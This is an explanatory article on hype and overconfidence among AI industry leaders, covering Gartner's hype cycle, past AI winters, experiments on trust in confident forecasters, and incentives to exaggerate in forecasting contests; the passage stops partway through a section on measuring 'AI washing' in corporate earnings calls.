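# Overconfidence and self-promotion among AI industry leaders

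## What is hype, and do new technologies follow a "hype cycle"?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do work that requires intelligence in people, such as translating a text, holding a conversation or writing a program. The founders and executives of AI companies, and the commentators who follow them, often predict with great certainty when machines will match people, which jobs will disappear and what the next product will be able to do. Investors, governments, employers and students choosing a career act on these predictions. Some of the predictions have come true, others came true late, and others failed.

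Psychologists study such claims by comparing how sure people are with how often they are right. Sociologists study how public promises affect the people who hear them, whether or not the promises come true. Consultants and investors have looked for a regular pattern in how enthusiasm for a technology rises and falls. Many of these people use the word "hype", which in ordinary speech can mean anything from optimism to fraud.

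Hype here means public promotion that raises expectations of a technology above what the evidence at the time supports. Suppose the founder of a battery company has a cell that has survived 200 charges in the laboratory. If she says she hopes to reach 2,000, she is being optimistic and misleads nobody. If careful tests point to 2,000 and she says so, but the cell fails at 900, she has made an error. If she announces, based only on the 200 charges, that her battery will end the use of oil within five years, that is hype, even if the prediction comes true. If she tells investors that the cell has already survived 2,000 charges, knowing that it has not, that is fraud, which is roughly a knowing falsehood that gets money from people.

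Some scholars include intention in their definition of hype. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes it as exaggerated talk designed to persuade people that a technological change is both desirable and inevitable. That may fit many cases, but outsiders can seldom tell what a speaker intended, while they can compare a claim with the evidence available at the time. Hype also needs more than one person, as the political scientist Jascha Bareis says in an interview for *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* (Hendrix, 2026). For example, an executive makes a claim, a journalist who wants clicks repeats it, and readers pass it on.

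### Overconfidence and calibration

Overconfidence means being surer of a judgement, or of one's own ability, than one's accuracy warrants. Overconfidence and hype can exist separately. A salesman may promote a product he privately doubts, and a scientist may be far too sure of a theory she never mentions outside her laboratory. Psychologists distinguish three forms of overconfidence.

- Overestimation means overrating one's own performance: a student thinks she got eight answers out of ten right, and she got five.
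- Overplacement means ranking oneself too high among others: a driver with an average record puts himself in the top tenth.
- Overprecision means being too sure of an estimate: an engineer gives ranges that he is 90% sure of, and the true figure falls outside half of them.

These errors do not always occur together. On a hard test, people tend to overestimate their own score but rank themselves below others, and on an easy test the pattern tends to reverse. So a founder who is modest about how her company compares with its rivals can still be much too sure of a date she has predicted.

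Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches results. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of the 100 days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. A single dry day doesn't show that she is poorly calibrated, because she expected about 30 of them, so measuring calibration requires many forecasts, each with a probability and a clear outcome. Industry leaders seldom attach probabilities to their public claims, and a claim that something will happen "soon" has no deadline. Usually one can check only whether a claim came true by its stated date, which is a cruder test.

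### Promises as actions

Calibration treats a forecast as a guess about the world, but the sociology of expectations, a research tradition that took shape in the 1990s, also treats it as an action. A promise changes what its hearers do, which can affect whether it comes true. The Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente described this in 1993 as a cycle of promises and requirements. Fuel cells are an example. They make electricity from hydrogen, and carmakers once expected them to replace the petrol engine.

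Someone first makes a broad promise, such as that fuel cells could power cars. The promise is easy to make, and nobody can yet disprove it. It gives fuel cell engineers a reason to ask for money and a ministry a reason to grant it, and the money lets the engineers work for some years without having to turn a profit. Others, such as suppliers and university departments, join because they can now see a place for themselves in the plan.

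Funders then want to know what they are paying for, so the promise that fuel cells "could power cars" becomes a specific target, such as a given price and lifetime by a given year. Engineers who never made the promise now have to meet that target, and other firms plan around the date.

By this point, even a carmaker that doubts fuel cells starts a small research programme, because it would waste only some research money if they failed but might lose its business if they succeeded without it. Other firms then see the programme as one more reason to believe in fuel cells. Kornelia Konrad's work, reviewed by Shi and Herniman (2023) in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, describes how people come to take shared expectations for granted as social facts, and how these expectations coordinate groups with little else in common.

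Finally, people compare the results with the targets. The promoters then strengthen the promise, tone it down or drop it. Often they repair it by moving the date or naming an easier use, and the loop starts again.

This can happen without anyone lying or even being overconfident. The doubting carmaker is acting sensibly, given what everyone else is doing. Heavy investment is therefore weaker evidence for a promise than it looks, since some of it is a response to other investment.

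The loop also depends on its last step, the comparison with results. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that promises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, avoid this comparison. He coins the term "deep hype" for promises of a transformed civilisation set in a future so vague that nobody can check them now, which lets attention and investment continue far longer than usual. The argument holds for the vaguest claims, but several leaders have attached years to their AGI forecasts, which can be checked when those years arrive.

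### Gartner's chart

The best-known model of how expectations for new technologies change is the "hype cycle" from Gartner, an American consultancy that advises companies on technology. In 1995, its analyst Jackie Fenn noticed that new technologies tended to attract press attention, lose it and often disappear, and that some came back after a year or two, as her colleague Mark Raskino recounts in The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*. Fenn drew this pattern as a curve that rises steeply, falls sharply, then climbs gradually and levels off.

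Linden and Fenn (2003) describe the hype cycle stage by stage in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*. It begins with a "technology trigger", a breakthrough or public demonstration that gets people talking when only laboratory prototypes exist. Press coverage then grows and the first products appear, expensive and hard to use. Bluetooth headsets cost $200 in 2002, although Linden and Fenn expected the chip inside to eventually cost about $5. At the "peak of inflated expectations", many small vendors enter the market, most large companies watch without buying, and early investors may sell.

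Public failures follow. In the "trough of disillusionment," the press loses interest and vendors merge or close, while the surviving firms fix their products. Fewer than 5% of the eventual customers have adopted the technology by this point. On the "slope of enlightenment," second and third versions go on sale, buyers learn what the technology is good for, and adoption climbs to about 30%. The "plateau of productivity" is the start of mainstream use.

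The hype cycle combines expectations and adoption, which other models treat separately. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025), a paper on an earlier wave of AI, describes it as a wave of expectation laid over the slow S-shaped curve of adoption, and adds that the literature has barely worked out how the two interact. Until that is worked out, nobody can use the model to predict how deep a trough will be or how long it will last.

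Fenn meant the chart as a warning to buyers. *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, a book chapter that draws on interviews with her, describes how companies began using it to time their purchases. The trough came to look like a good time to buy because Fenn's curve, unlike an ordinary boom-and-bust cycle, has a recovery drawn into it.

### Do technologies follow the curve?

Linden and Fenn wrote that most technologies follow the cycle because human nature stays the same whatever the technology, but their report lists many exceptions. Text messaging and instant messaging skipped the peak and the trough. "Phoenix" technologies alternate repeatedly between enthusiasm and disappointment, "ghost" technologies work but find no buyers, and others disappear when a rival overtakes them. Estimates of the cycle's length also vary widely. Linden and Fenn allowed two to four years for fast technologies,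 five to eight for normal ones and up to two decades for slow ones. Gartner now says three to five years is common, while Raskino told The Irish Times 10 to 30. With so many permitted exceptions and no fixed duration, hardly any single technology could prove the curve wrong, so it can be tested only by counting how many technologies follow it.

Academics have produced few such counts. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's technology data for the pattern, found inconsistencies in its reports, and suggested that researchers look for peaks and disappointments inside older life-cycle models instead. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, examined the theory behind the chart and a series of Gartner's reports. Steinert co-wrote both papers, so they are not fully independent checks. Shi and Herniman, reviewing the field,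 complain that researchers do not agree on what the vertical axis measures. Gartner first labelled it visibility and later expectations.

Some evidence does support the hype cycle. Shi and Herniman describe a study by Alkemade and Suurs, who analysed several thousand public statements about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008 and found signs of a hype cycle in all three technologies they followed. The study's strength is that it did not rely on Gartner's judgement, but it covers one industry in one small country. In *Picking the ICT technology winners*, Kaivo-Oja, Lauraéus and Knudsen studied a much larger sample of 151 technologies on Gartner's charts from 2008 to 2017. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites their work as showing that most technologies pass through all five stages. The data are a problem, however, because Gartner's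 analysts decide by consensus where each technology sits on the curve, and in the early stages they go more by the attention it gets than by its maturity. If the analysts believe in the curve, their placements will tend to follow it.

Following technologies over many years avoids part of this problem, because it shows which ones vanish from the charts. The investor Michael Mullany did this in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). Of the technologies on the first chart, from 1995, object-oriented programming became commonplace, "emergent computing" disappeared, and speech recognition, which looked nearly ready, took decades more. *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (The Economist, 2024) extended his work with Gartner's data and its own calculations. It found that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies went from excitement through despondency to wide use, and that six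 in ten of those that fell into the trough did not come back.

These estimates imply that about half of the technologies reached the trough, since a fifth is four tenths of a half. The rest rose steadily, like cloud computing, or did something else. Raskino says about 40% of the innovations Gartner tracks eventually reach the plateau. That is consistent with The Economist's fifth, because he counts every technology that gets there by any route, but it suggests that perhaps half of those that reach the plateau don't go through the full cycle.

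The chart is a decent description of one common path but a poor forecast. It gives people a vocabulary, and its advice not to buy a technology because everyone is talking about it, or ignore it because they have stopped, is sound with or without the curve. The mistake is to treat disappointment as a sign of coming success. The Economist quotes the economics commentator Noah Smith, who expected AI to go through a giant build-out, a huge bust and a slow revival "like every other technology". By the magazine's numbers, a technology in the trough has about a four in ten chance of getting out. The odds seem better than that because people remember technologies that recovered, such as railways and the internet, while few remember ones that did not, such as carbon nanotubes.

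### AI's earlier booms and winters

AI has never fitted the curve well. Linden and Fenn put it among the phoenix technologies in 2003. By then it had been through two rounds of excitement and two "AI winters", slumps in which the press loses interest and funders withdraw.

AI research dates from the mid-1950s, and for most of the following two decades it depended on public money, chiefly from the American defence research agency now called DARPA. Programs proved theorems and played draughts, and the chatbot ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist. Leading researchers, including Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, predicted human-level machines within a generation.

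In Britain, the Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to assess AI research. His 1973 report found that AI had fallen far short of its promises and gave a technical reason, the "combinatorial explosion". A program that must choose among ten options at each step faces 1,000 possible sequences after three steps and ten billion after ten, so methods that worked well on toy problems failed on real ones. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, objected that Lighthill had judged AI as a bridge between automation and brain research and had missed its own subject, how problem-solving works. Britain still stopped funding AI at all but a few universities, and DARPA, under pressure from Congress to fund work with direct military use, also cut its AI funding.

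The second boom came from the business use of expert systems, programs that applied hundreds or thousands of "if this, then that" rules. Engineers wrote the rules after questioning human specialists. One of these programs, XCON, checked and completed customers' orders at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Japan announced a ten-year "Fifth Generation" programme to build intelligent computers. Like van Lente's doubting carmaker, Britain and the United States were afraid of falling behind, and they started large programmes in reply.

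The market collapsed in 1987. Many expert systems ran on expensive specialised computers, and when ordinary workstations became fast enough to replace these machines, their makers lost their customers almost at once. The programs also became expensive to maintain, new rules could interfere with old ones, and cases the rules didn't cover produced nonsense. DARPA cut its spending again, and Japan's programme ended in the early 1990s without reaching its main goals. Some writers therefore date the second winter to the 1987 crash, while others, such as Galanos (2023) in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, date it to the early 1990s.

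Galanos doubts that "winter" is the right word. It implies a season that must return, and it treats AI as a single technology when AI is a bundle of techniques, some of which kept improving while the label was out of favour. Linden and Fenn support the second point, noting that in the 1990s machine learning joined with statistics and continued as "data mining". The pressure behind the booms remains, though. Galanos interviewed 25 UK-based AI specialists, who reported that hype could harm their research. Many also admitted to slightly exaggerating their promises when they needed funds.

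### How the present boom differs

Governments and a few corporate customers paid for the earlier AI booms, and a handful of officials could end them. In the boom that began with the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are spending vast sums of their own, while venture capital and the stock market supply much of the rest. The historian Thomas Haigh, quoted in the forum post *Criticism of AI hypes*, notes that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, became the most valuable company in the world in June 2024. No single report could cut off this money as Lighthill's did, but a fall in share prices would hurt far more people.

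The number of users has no precedent in the field. Expert systems were used by specialists inside companies. The Economist's *Welcome to the AI trough of disillusionment* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, put ChatGPT's weekly users at some 800 million in 2025, twice as many as in February of that year. Companies adopted AI more slowly. The Economist's 2024 article cited a Census Bureau figure that 5.1% of American firms used AI to produce goods and services, and concluded that AI had yet to prove its worth to the real economy.

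That judgement is now dated, mostly because of the third difference, which is results. The first two waves stalled because their methods failed outside small, tidy problems. Present systems translate, transcribe speech and write working software for anyone who asks, and they have kept improving as their makers enlarged them. Gartner reports in its latest chart for AI that customers' worries about generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, have shifted from what the models can do, which was Lighthill's complaint, to whether applications are reliable and pay for themselves.

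Gartner has placed generative AI past the peak of its hype cycle, as its analysts explain in *Understanding the Hype Cycle*. *Has the AI hype peaked?*, from the Spanish business school Esade, reports public data that point to growing popularity instead. Both can be right, since managers may be disappointed with their AI projects while more people take up the tools. A crash would not settle the question either, since investors in Britain's railways lost their money in a 19th-century crash and the companies still went on to lay the track.

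## Why do confident forecasters win trust and attention?

Most people who hear a forecast about a new technology can't check it, because the predicted date is years away and they don't know enough to judge the reasoning. They can, however, hear how sure the forecaster sounds. Psychologists use the term "confidence heuristic" for the habit of taking a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge. The habit is often reasonable, because people who know a subject tend to speak about it more confidently than people who don't. A tourist who asks two strangers for directions does well to follow the one who doesn't hesitate. The habit fails when speakers are overconfident, or when they learn that they can win trust just by sounding sure.

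### Experiments with confident advisers

In 2004 the psychologists Paul Price and Eric Stone published a test of whether people prefer confident forecasters, described in Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors*. College students watched two fictional advisers estimate the chances that 24 fictional stocks would rise. The advisers were right equally often, but one was more certain. Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser, and most thought that this adviser knew more.

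Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, suggest why the students might have seen it that way. The overconfident adviser added 15 percentage points to the moderate adviser's estimates, turning 65% into 80%, for example. Both leaned the right way on 18 of the 24 stocks. On those 18, the overconfident adviser gave the actual outcome a higher probability, so a student who compared the two one stock at a time would have seen the overconfident adviser win 18 times and lose six. This comparison ignores the size of each win and loss, and exaggeration does the most harm to accuracy when the forecast is wrong. Price and Stone allowed that the students, who favoured the exaggerating adviser, may have liked clear-cut judgements rather than confidence itself.

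Sah and colleagues then ran two experiments that gave listeners more reason to care about accuracy. In the first, 184 people, nearly all students, guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs by assigning probabilities to 14 ten-pound ranges. They then read which range a fictional adviser recommended and how sure the adviser was. The experimenters told them that the adviser had seen a full-body picture. Participants could revise their guesses afterward, and good guesses earned tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes.

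Each participant had one of four advisers. Two advisers were about 95% confident on average, and two were about 30% confident. In each pair, one adviser named the correct weight band for all of the first five photographs, and the other missed by two to four bands every time. Participants learned the person's real weight after each of these photographs, so they could see the adviser's errors.

Under these conditions, confidence made advisers more credible only when they were right. On a five-point scale of credibility, participants gave the confident, accurate adviser 4.0 and the hesitant, accurate one 3.7. They gave the hesitant adviser who was wrong 2.8 and the confident one who was wrong 2.2. Sah and colleagues also measured influence, as the share of the distance that people moved from their first guess towards the advice. Someone who guessed 150 pounds, heard 170 and changed to 160 had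 moved 50% of the way. On five further photographs, where nobody learned the true weight, participants moved 84% of the way towards an adviser who had been accurate earlier and 54% towards one who had not. The adviser's earlier confidence made no reliable difference to influence.

For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 377 people, again mostly students, and varied how easily they could check the adviser's accuracy. Some learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right, and others learned nothing. A third group could buy this information for one lottery ticket per photograph, and each photograph could earn them at most two tickets. The table shows how far participants in each group moved towards the advice, as a share of the full distance.

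| What participants could learn about accuracy | Confident adviser | Hesitant adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, free of charge | 72% | 63% (no reliable difference) |
| Nothing | 93% | 60% |
| Whatever they paid for | 77% | 54% |

Participants who learned nothing about the advisers' accuracy followed bad advice as readily as good. They had some doubts about confident advisers, rating the confident, accurate adviser's credibility at about 3.5, compared with 4.4 among participants who had seen that adviser's record. Yet they moved just as far towards the advice.

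Among participants who could pay for the information, 44% did so at least once, but they bought it on only 22% of the occasions when they could have. Of those with a hesitant adviser, 53% checked at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. The experimenters assigned advisers at random, so this drop in checking is an effect of confidence. People who never paid moved 83% of the way towards a confident adviser and 42% towards a hesitant one, while people who paid moved about two thirds of the way towards either. Participants chose whether to pay, so this difference between the two groups may partly reflect what sort of person checks. Confidence therefore protects a bad forecaster both by persuading people and by making them less likely to look for errors.

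These findings are compatible with Price and Stone's because the studies were designed differently. Price and Stone's students saw the outcomes but apparently had no money at stake, and their two advisers were equally accurate and only 15 points apart in confidence. Each participant in the weight-guessing study saw only one adviser, who was either always right or always wrong, and the confident advisers were about 65 points surer than the hesitant ones. Sah and colleagues suggest that modest exaggeration may help an adviser because listeners fail to notice it, while gross exaggeration backfires as soon as the errors are obvious.

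People can benefit from overconfidence even when it is sincere. Lamba and Nityananda (2014), in *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, studied 73 first-year students in London who met in small weekly tutorials. After the first tutorial, each student privately predicted the next assignment grade of everyone in the group, including their own, and earned a pound for each exact prediction. Students who overrated themselves were also overrated by their classmates, even after the researchers controlled for actual grades. The correlation was 0.31 for grades and 0.42 for rank in the group, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Six weeks later the correlations were 0.40 and 0.47, so spending more time together had not corrected the impression. The sample was small and consisted mostly of young women studying psychology or anthropology, but the study does show the effect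 outside the laboratory, among people whose inflated opinion of themselves was apparently sincere.

Confidence doesn't impress everyone. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a few short puzzles whose intuitive answers are wrong. People who did poorly took high confidence as a sign of expertise. People who did well rated moderately confident forecasters as more expert and tended to see great confidence as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation suggested that near-certainty was justified. This held for financial advice, product performance and sports results. Forecasters also seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next. An adviser who is 90% sure of one thing and 55% sure of another can therefore seem more expert than one who is 85% sure of everything, despite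 being less confident on average.

A speaker can also sound confident while giving an uncertain forecast, as in "I have studied this for years, and I put the chance at 60%." Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) reports a series of studies in which Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons separated the adviser's confidence from the uncertainty of the advice. People judged confident advisers favourably, but they did not mind advice that was explicitly uncertain. So a leader who gives a range of dates for a breakthrough probably loses less trust than he fears, as long as he doesn't sound unsure of himself.

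### When only first place pays

In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) had advisers sell their advice in laboratory markets. The advisers' overconfidence helped them sell. They were more overconfident when they competed with other sellers than when each had a single customer, and this was also true when some advisers were better than others.

Some of this may be bad judgement, but a forecaster with perfect judgement would also exaggerate in certain contests. She would have no reason to exaggerate if her employer scored her by squared error, which is the squared difference between her forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), with lower scores being better. Suppose she believes an event is 60% likely. If she reports 60%, her expected error is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If she reports 50% or 70%, it rises to 0.25, and if she reports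 100%, it rises to 0.40. She does best by reporting what she believes. Statisticians call a scoring method with this property a proper scoring rule, and meteorologists developed such rules in the 1950s to reward honest forecasts.

Now suppose that she has a rival who also believes the event is 60% likely, and that the employer gives a prize only to the forecaster with the lower error. In this winner-take-all contest, each aims to beat the other rather than to be accurate. If both report 60%, they tie, and each has an even chance of the prize. If she reports 61% instead, she is closer to the truth whenever the event happens, so she wins 60% of the time. Her rival can see this too, and reports 62%. Each has a reason to go slightly above the other until both report 100%. Neither then gains by going lower, because a lower report wins only if the event doesn't happen, which is 40% of the time,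 while a tie gives each a 50% chance.

Neither rival has gained anything, since each still has an even chance of the prize, but the expected squared error of the forecasts the employer receives has risen from 0.24 to 0.40. Both rivals knew throughout that the event was 60% likely, so the increase did not come from poor judgement.

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, analysed the general case, in which forecasters care partly about their score and partly about beating someone else. Such forecasters typically exaggerate towards zero or one, so people whose private judgements are well calibrated can look overconfident in public. Lichtendahl and Winkler add that a listener who understands the contest can correct for the exaggeration. In the example, though, the listener learns only that the two rivals think the event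 more likely than not, because they would also report 100% if they believed it 95% likely.

The rivals need not agree for this to happen. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters who believe an event is 80% and 90% likely. If both are honest, the one who says 80% wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins whenever it happens, which by her own estimate raises her chance of winning to 80%. The paper also describes a 2017 contest on the data-science platform Kaggle to predict American college basketball results. The winner, Andrew Landgraf, modelled both the games and the entries his competitors were likely to submit. He then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five, rather than the one he expected to be most accurate.

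Even organisations set up to produce good forecasts can reward distorted ones. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, examined several websites where volunteers forecast public events. Tournaments on one of them, Metaculus, paid only the top few places, which gave entrants a reason to distort their probabilities and withhold useful information from one another.

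Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can make honest forecasting the best strategy in every case. Their solution is a lottery in which a better score gives a better chance of winning. With two forecasters, each starts with a 50% chance and gains or loses half the difference between their scores. Against a rival who reports 100% on the 60% event, an honest forecaster would win about 58% of the time, because half the gap between 0.40 and 0.24 is 0.08. Exaggerating therefore lowers the rival's chance of winning. However, nobody runs such a lottery to allocate public attention.

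Competition can also make forecasts less extreme. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) examines contests over many events, where forecasters often assume that honesty wins in the long run. In its example, one forecaster knows the true odds of every event, while the others know nothing and would honestly say 50% each time. The expert can lose only through bad luck, and she can reduce that risk by moving her reports towards everyone else's. If the true chances are all 90% or 10%, she does better by reporting 70% and 30% than by staying close to the truth, for any number of events above about 30. Monroe and colleagues compare her to a sports team that slows the game down to protect its lead.

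Ignorant forecasters have an incentive to take long shots, like a team that is behind. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, an expert reports 0%, and a rival has no idea. If the rival honestly says 50%, he beats the expert only if the event happens, which is 10% of the time. If he instead pretends to be certain, tossing a coin to choose between 0% and 100%, his chance of winning triples to 30%, because half the time he ties with the expert, and ties are broken at random.

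Monroe and colleagues also found that two contestants report roughly what they believe when each has a real chance of winning and is unsure enough about the other's ability and about the events they are forecasting. So exaggeration should be worst among forecasters who have fallen behind or who compete on only one or two big questions.

### Why a correct long shot can be a bad sign

A forecaster who takes long shots will occasionally be right, and people remember it. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), the management scholars Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue that a correct forecast of an extreme event can be evidence of poor judgement.

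Suppose 100 forecasters must say each year whether a rare event, such as a market crash, will happen, and it happens in one year out of 20. Ten of the forecasters are bold and predict it half the time, more or less at random. The other ninety are careful and predict it 1% of the time. In a year when the event happens, on average five bold forecasters and 0.9 careful ones will have predicted it. So about 85% of the correct forecasters that year are bold, although the bold are only a tenth of the group.

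Over all years, the bold forecasters are right 50% of the time, because they are in effect tossing a coin, and the careful ones are right about 94% of the time. A newspaper that looked for people who foresaw the crash would mostly find bold forecasters, who are less accurate overall.

Careful forecasters can be right 95% of the time simply by never predicting a crash, which makes them useless as a warning. Bold forecasters are no better at warning people, because they predict crashes equally often in crash years and ordinary years. Someone who hears them predict a crash should still think it has a 1-in-20 chance.

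A harder objection is that some people who make bold calls really are better forecasters. Suppose the group gains one gifted forecaster, who predicts 80% of crashes and raises a false alarm in only 1% of other years. After one correct call, the chance that the caller is the gifted one is about 12%. It rises to 20% after two crashes called correctly in a row and passes 50% only after five, which would take about a century. False alarms identify the gifted forecaster much sooner, since a bold forecaster has only a one in 32 chance of getting through five years without a crash and raising no false alarm. A listener who wants to know whether someone is gifted should therefore ask what else that person predicted, including when a pessimist who predicts a crash every year is finally right.

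Denrell and Fang tested the idea on three years of quarterly interest rate and inflation forecasts that The Wall Street Journal collected from economists, according to Warwick Business School, where Denrell worked. The analyst who correctly predicted the most unusual outcomes (six) had the worst record overall. That analyst's forecasts missed the actual figures by 41.5%, compared with an average of 17.4% for the others, according to an interview with Denrell (2013), *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*. In two laboratory experiments, the people whose extreme predictions had come true were also the worst predictors on average.

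The interview also describes Sung Won Sohn, an economist who came closest to the actual outcome in the last period of the data, when he was one of the few to expect high inflation. He credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker who could not keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two preceding periods he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains why he and others like him sometimes come top. Extreme outcomes are rare, so a person who weighs all the available information seldom predicts one, while a person who reacts strongly to a single signal often does. Fang warns there that prizes for the forecaster of the year may go to "a procession of cranks".

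The Wall Street Journal data cover three years and one kind of economic forecast, and the most striking comparison rests on a single analyst. The argument is stronger than those data because it follows from arithmetic whenever the event is rare and reckless forecasters are common enough. It is weaker where success depends heavily on skill. Denrell says that nobody wins the Olympic 100 metres by luck, but that luck plays a large part in trading and in starting a company, and people mistakenly treat a successful founder like a sprinter.

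### Fame and accuracy

If audiences like confidence and remember correct predictions more than wrong ones, fame should go to less accurate forecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found signs of this when he collected forecasts from political and economic experts over about two decades and compared them with events. The journalist Dan Gardner summarises the result in *clear confident and wrong*. Experts who had one big idea, liked simple explanations and reached confident conclusions did worse than chance. Those who drew on many sources, accepted uncertainty and admitted mistakes showed modest but real foresight. Tetlock also found that the more famous an expert was, the less accurate their forecasts were.

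Gardner thinks that the media and the public want clear and confident experts, so that is what they get. Accurate experts are harder to put on television. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Experts are Almost Always Wrong*, Tetlock describes them as "rather diffident about their own forecasting prowess" and sceptical of grand schemes. The correlation between fame and poor forecasting does not prove that overconfidence brings fame, because fame could also make people overconfident or leave them less time to study. In each case, the audience hears more from the worse forecasters. But Tetlock's experts were mostly famous for their opinions. Heads of technology companies are usually famous for their products, so their fame is at least evidence that they can build or sell something.

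### From the laboratory to the executive

An executive who predicts what AI will do in ten years is much like the adviser whose accuracy nobody could find out. Sah and colleagues give political candidates and management consultants as examples of people whose predictions are hard to assess because they are vague, carry many conditions and take too long to come true. Many forecasts about AI have the same faults. The laboratory evidence suggests that listeners will follow the most confident forecaster even if they have doubts about that person.

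When the date arrives, a failed forecast may damage credibility less than the first weight-guessing experiment suggests. Those participants saw five errors in a row within a few minutes, each with the right answer beside it. A member of the public has to remember the forecast, find its exact wording and decide whether what happened counts. That effort makes the situation more like the condition in which participants had to pay, where those with confident advisers checked least. By then the forecaster has usually made newer forecasts that nobody can check yet.

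Other differences make executives more persuasive than the advisers in the experiments, sometimes rightly so. The participants believed that their adviser had seen a better photograph. The head of an AI company has often seen an unreleased system, and may be confident for that reason. The experimenters made confidence unrelated to accuracy. Outside the laboratory the two often go together, though Sah and colleagues note that the link can be weak. A listener cannot tell how much of an executive's certainty comes from what he has seen.

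But the public knows that an executive has something to sell. The advisers in the weight-guessing experiments had no such interest, and Sah and colleagues did not test how an adviser's motives affect trust, though they expect them to matter. Real audiences also hear rival experts, and some listeners, like Palmeira and Heath's reflective participants, distrust great certainty. Nearly all the participants in the weight-guessing experiments were students reading a line of text about a small gamble. The experiments show that the confidence heuristic exists and what weakens it, but they can't show how strongly it affects an investor or a minister listening to a famous founder.

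The contest models fit the competition for attention only loosely. In the models, the prize comes after the event, and a wrong forecast loses it. An executive gets the headline on the day he makes the claim, whether or not it later comes true, so he has even less to lose by exaggerating than the rivals in the example. Denrell makes a similar point about sports pundits, for whom being right about the next game matters less than getting people to tune in. Exaggeration can still hurt a leader's reputation in the long run, which should matter more to one who expects to make many forecasts to the same audience.

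The models also imply that a speaker's beliefs are hard to infer from a forecast. An overconfident executive who says what he thinks may make the same announcement as a well-calibrated one who exaggerates to outdo a rival. Neither the boldness of the forecast nor its failure shows whether the speaker was overconfident or exaggerating.

Experts don't always become more careful after being proved wrong. Rutgers' *Expertise as a Liability?* describes six studies by Sanghoon Kang and Jerry Kim. In their experiments, baseball fans predicted the results of pitches and investors judged start-up companies, alongside people who knew less about either. People who considered themselves experts made over-precise predictions, with ranges too narrow for what they knew, 16.3% of the time, compared with 22.4% for novices. After both groups heard that they had been wrong, the rate fell to 13.2% for novices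 and rose to 27.1% for experts.

Kang and Kim found a similar reaction among real executives. They used a quarterly survey in which 2,000 to 3,000 chief financial officers of American companies forecast the return on the S&P 500, an index of large American shares. When the market had done worse than the officers had projected, the chance that their next forecast would be over-precise rose by 26%. Of these studies, this one is closest to the case of an AI executive, and the officers learned how accurate their forecasts were within months, not years. Kang and Kim think that criticism threatens experts' self-image and that experts defend it by sounding surer. Experts who first wrote a short paragraph about values that mattered to them became less overconfident after criticism and began to learn from it, as the novices had.

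## Do bold claims about AI bring in money?

A confident forecast may lead investors to bid up a company's shares, lenders to charge it less interest, and venture capitalists to fund it when they would have turned down a more modest rival. The experiments on confident advisers involved lottery tickets and small prizes, so they can't show how much a business gains from being trusted. Stock-market records offer better evidence, because researchers can compare what executives told investors with how the shares performed afterwards.

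Researchers who study whether bold claims about AI bring in money need a way to tell exaggeration from honest enthusiasm. AI washing means exaggerating or inventing a company's use of AI or the abilities of its AI. Regulators who suspect it can demand documents, and some have brought cases. Researchers who study hundreds of companies at once have to look for publicly visible signs of real work, such as specialist staff and patents.

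### Measuring talk and walk

Li (2025), in *AI Washing*, compared what American companies told investors about AI with how many AI specialists they employed. The sample has 20,135 quarterly observations of 721 companies from the start of 2016 to the middle of 2024.

The measure of "AI talk" comes from earnings calls, the quarterly conference calls in which executives present results to investors. Li used only the prepared remarks, because managers decide their content in advance. For each year, a language program picked out the 100 terms that executives used most like "AI", so the vocabulary could change from "big data" to "generative AI". Li then had ChatGPT read the passages containing these terms, and kept only those in which the company was investing in AI at the time, was doing the work itself and needed staff with AI skills to do it. The score is the number of AI terms, weighted by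 how close each is to "AI", as a share of all words spoken. The scores have a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of about 0.05, which is roughly three AI terms in a 5,000-word presentation.

"AI walk" is the percentage of a company's positions whose descriptions contain at least one of that year's AI terms, based on employees' résumés collected by the data firm Revelio Labs. The average was 0.39%. Li checked the measure against patents. When a company's walk was one standard deviation higher, it filed roughly 25% more AI patents in the next quarter, but when its talk was one standard deviation higher, it filed about 3% fewer.

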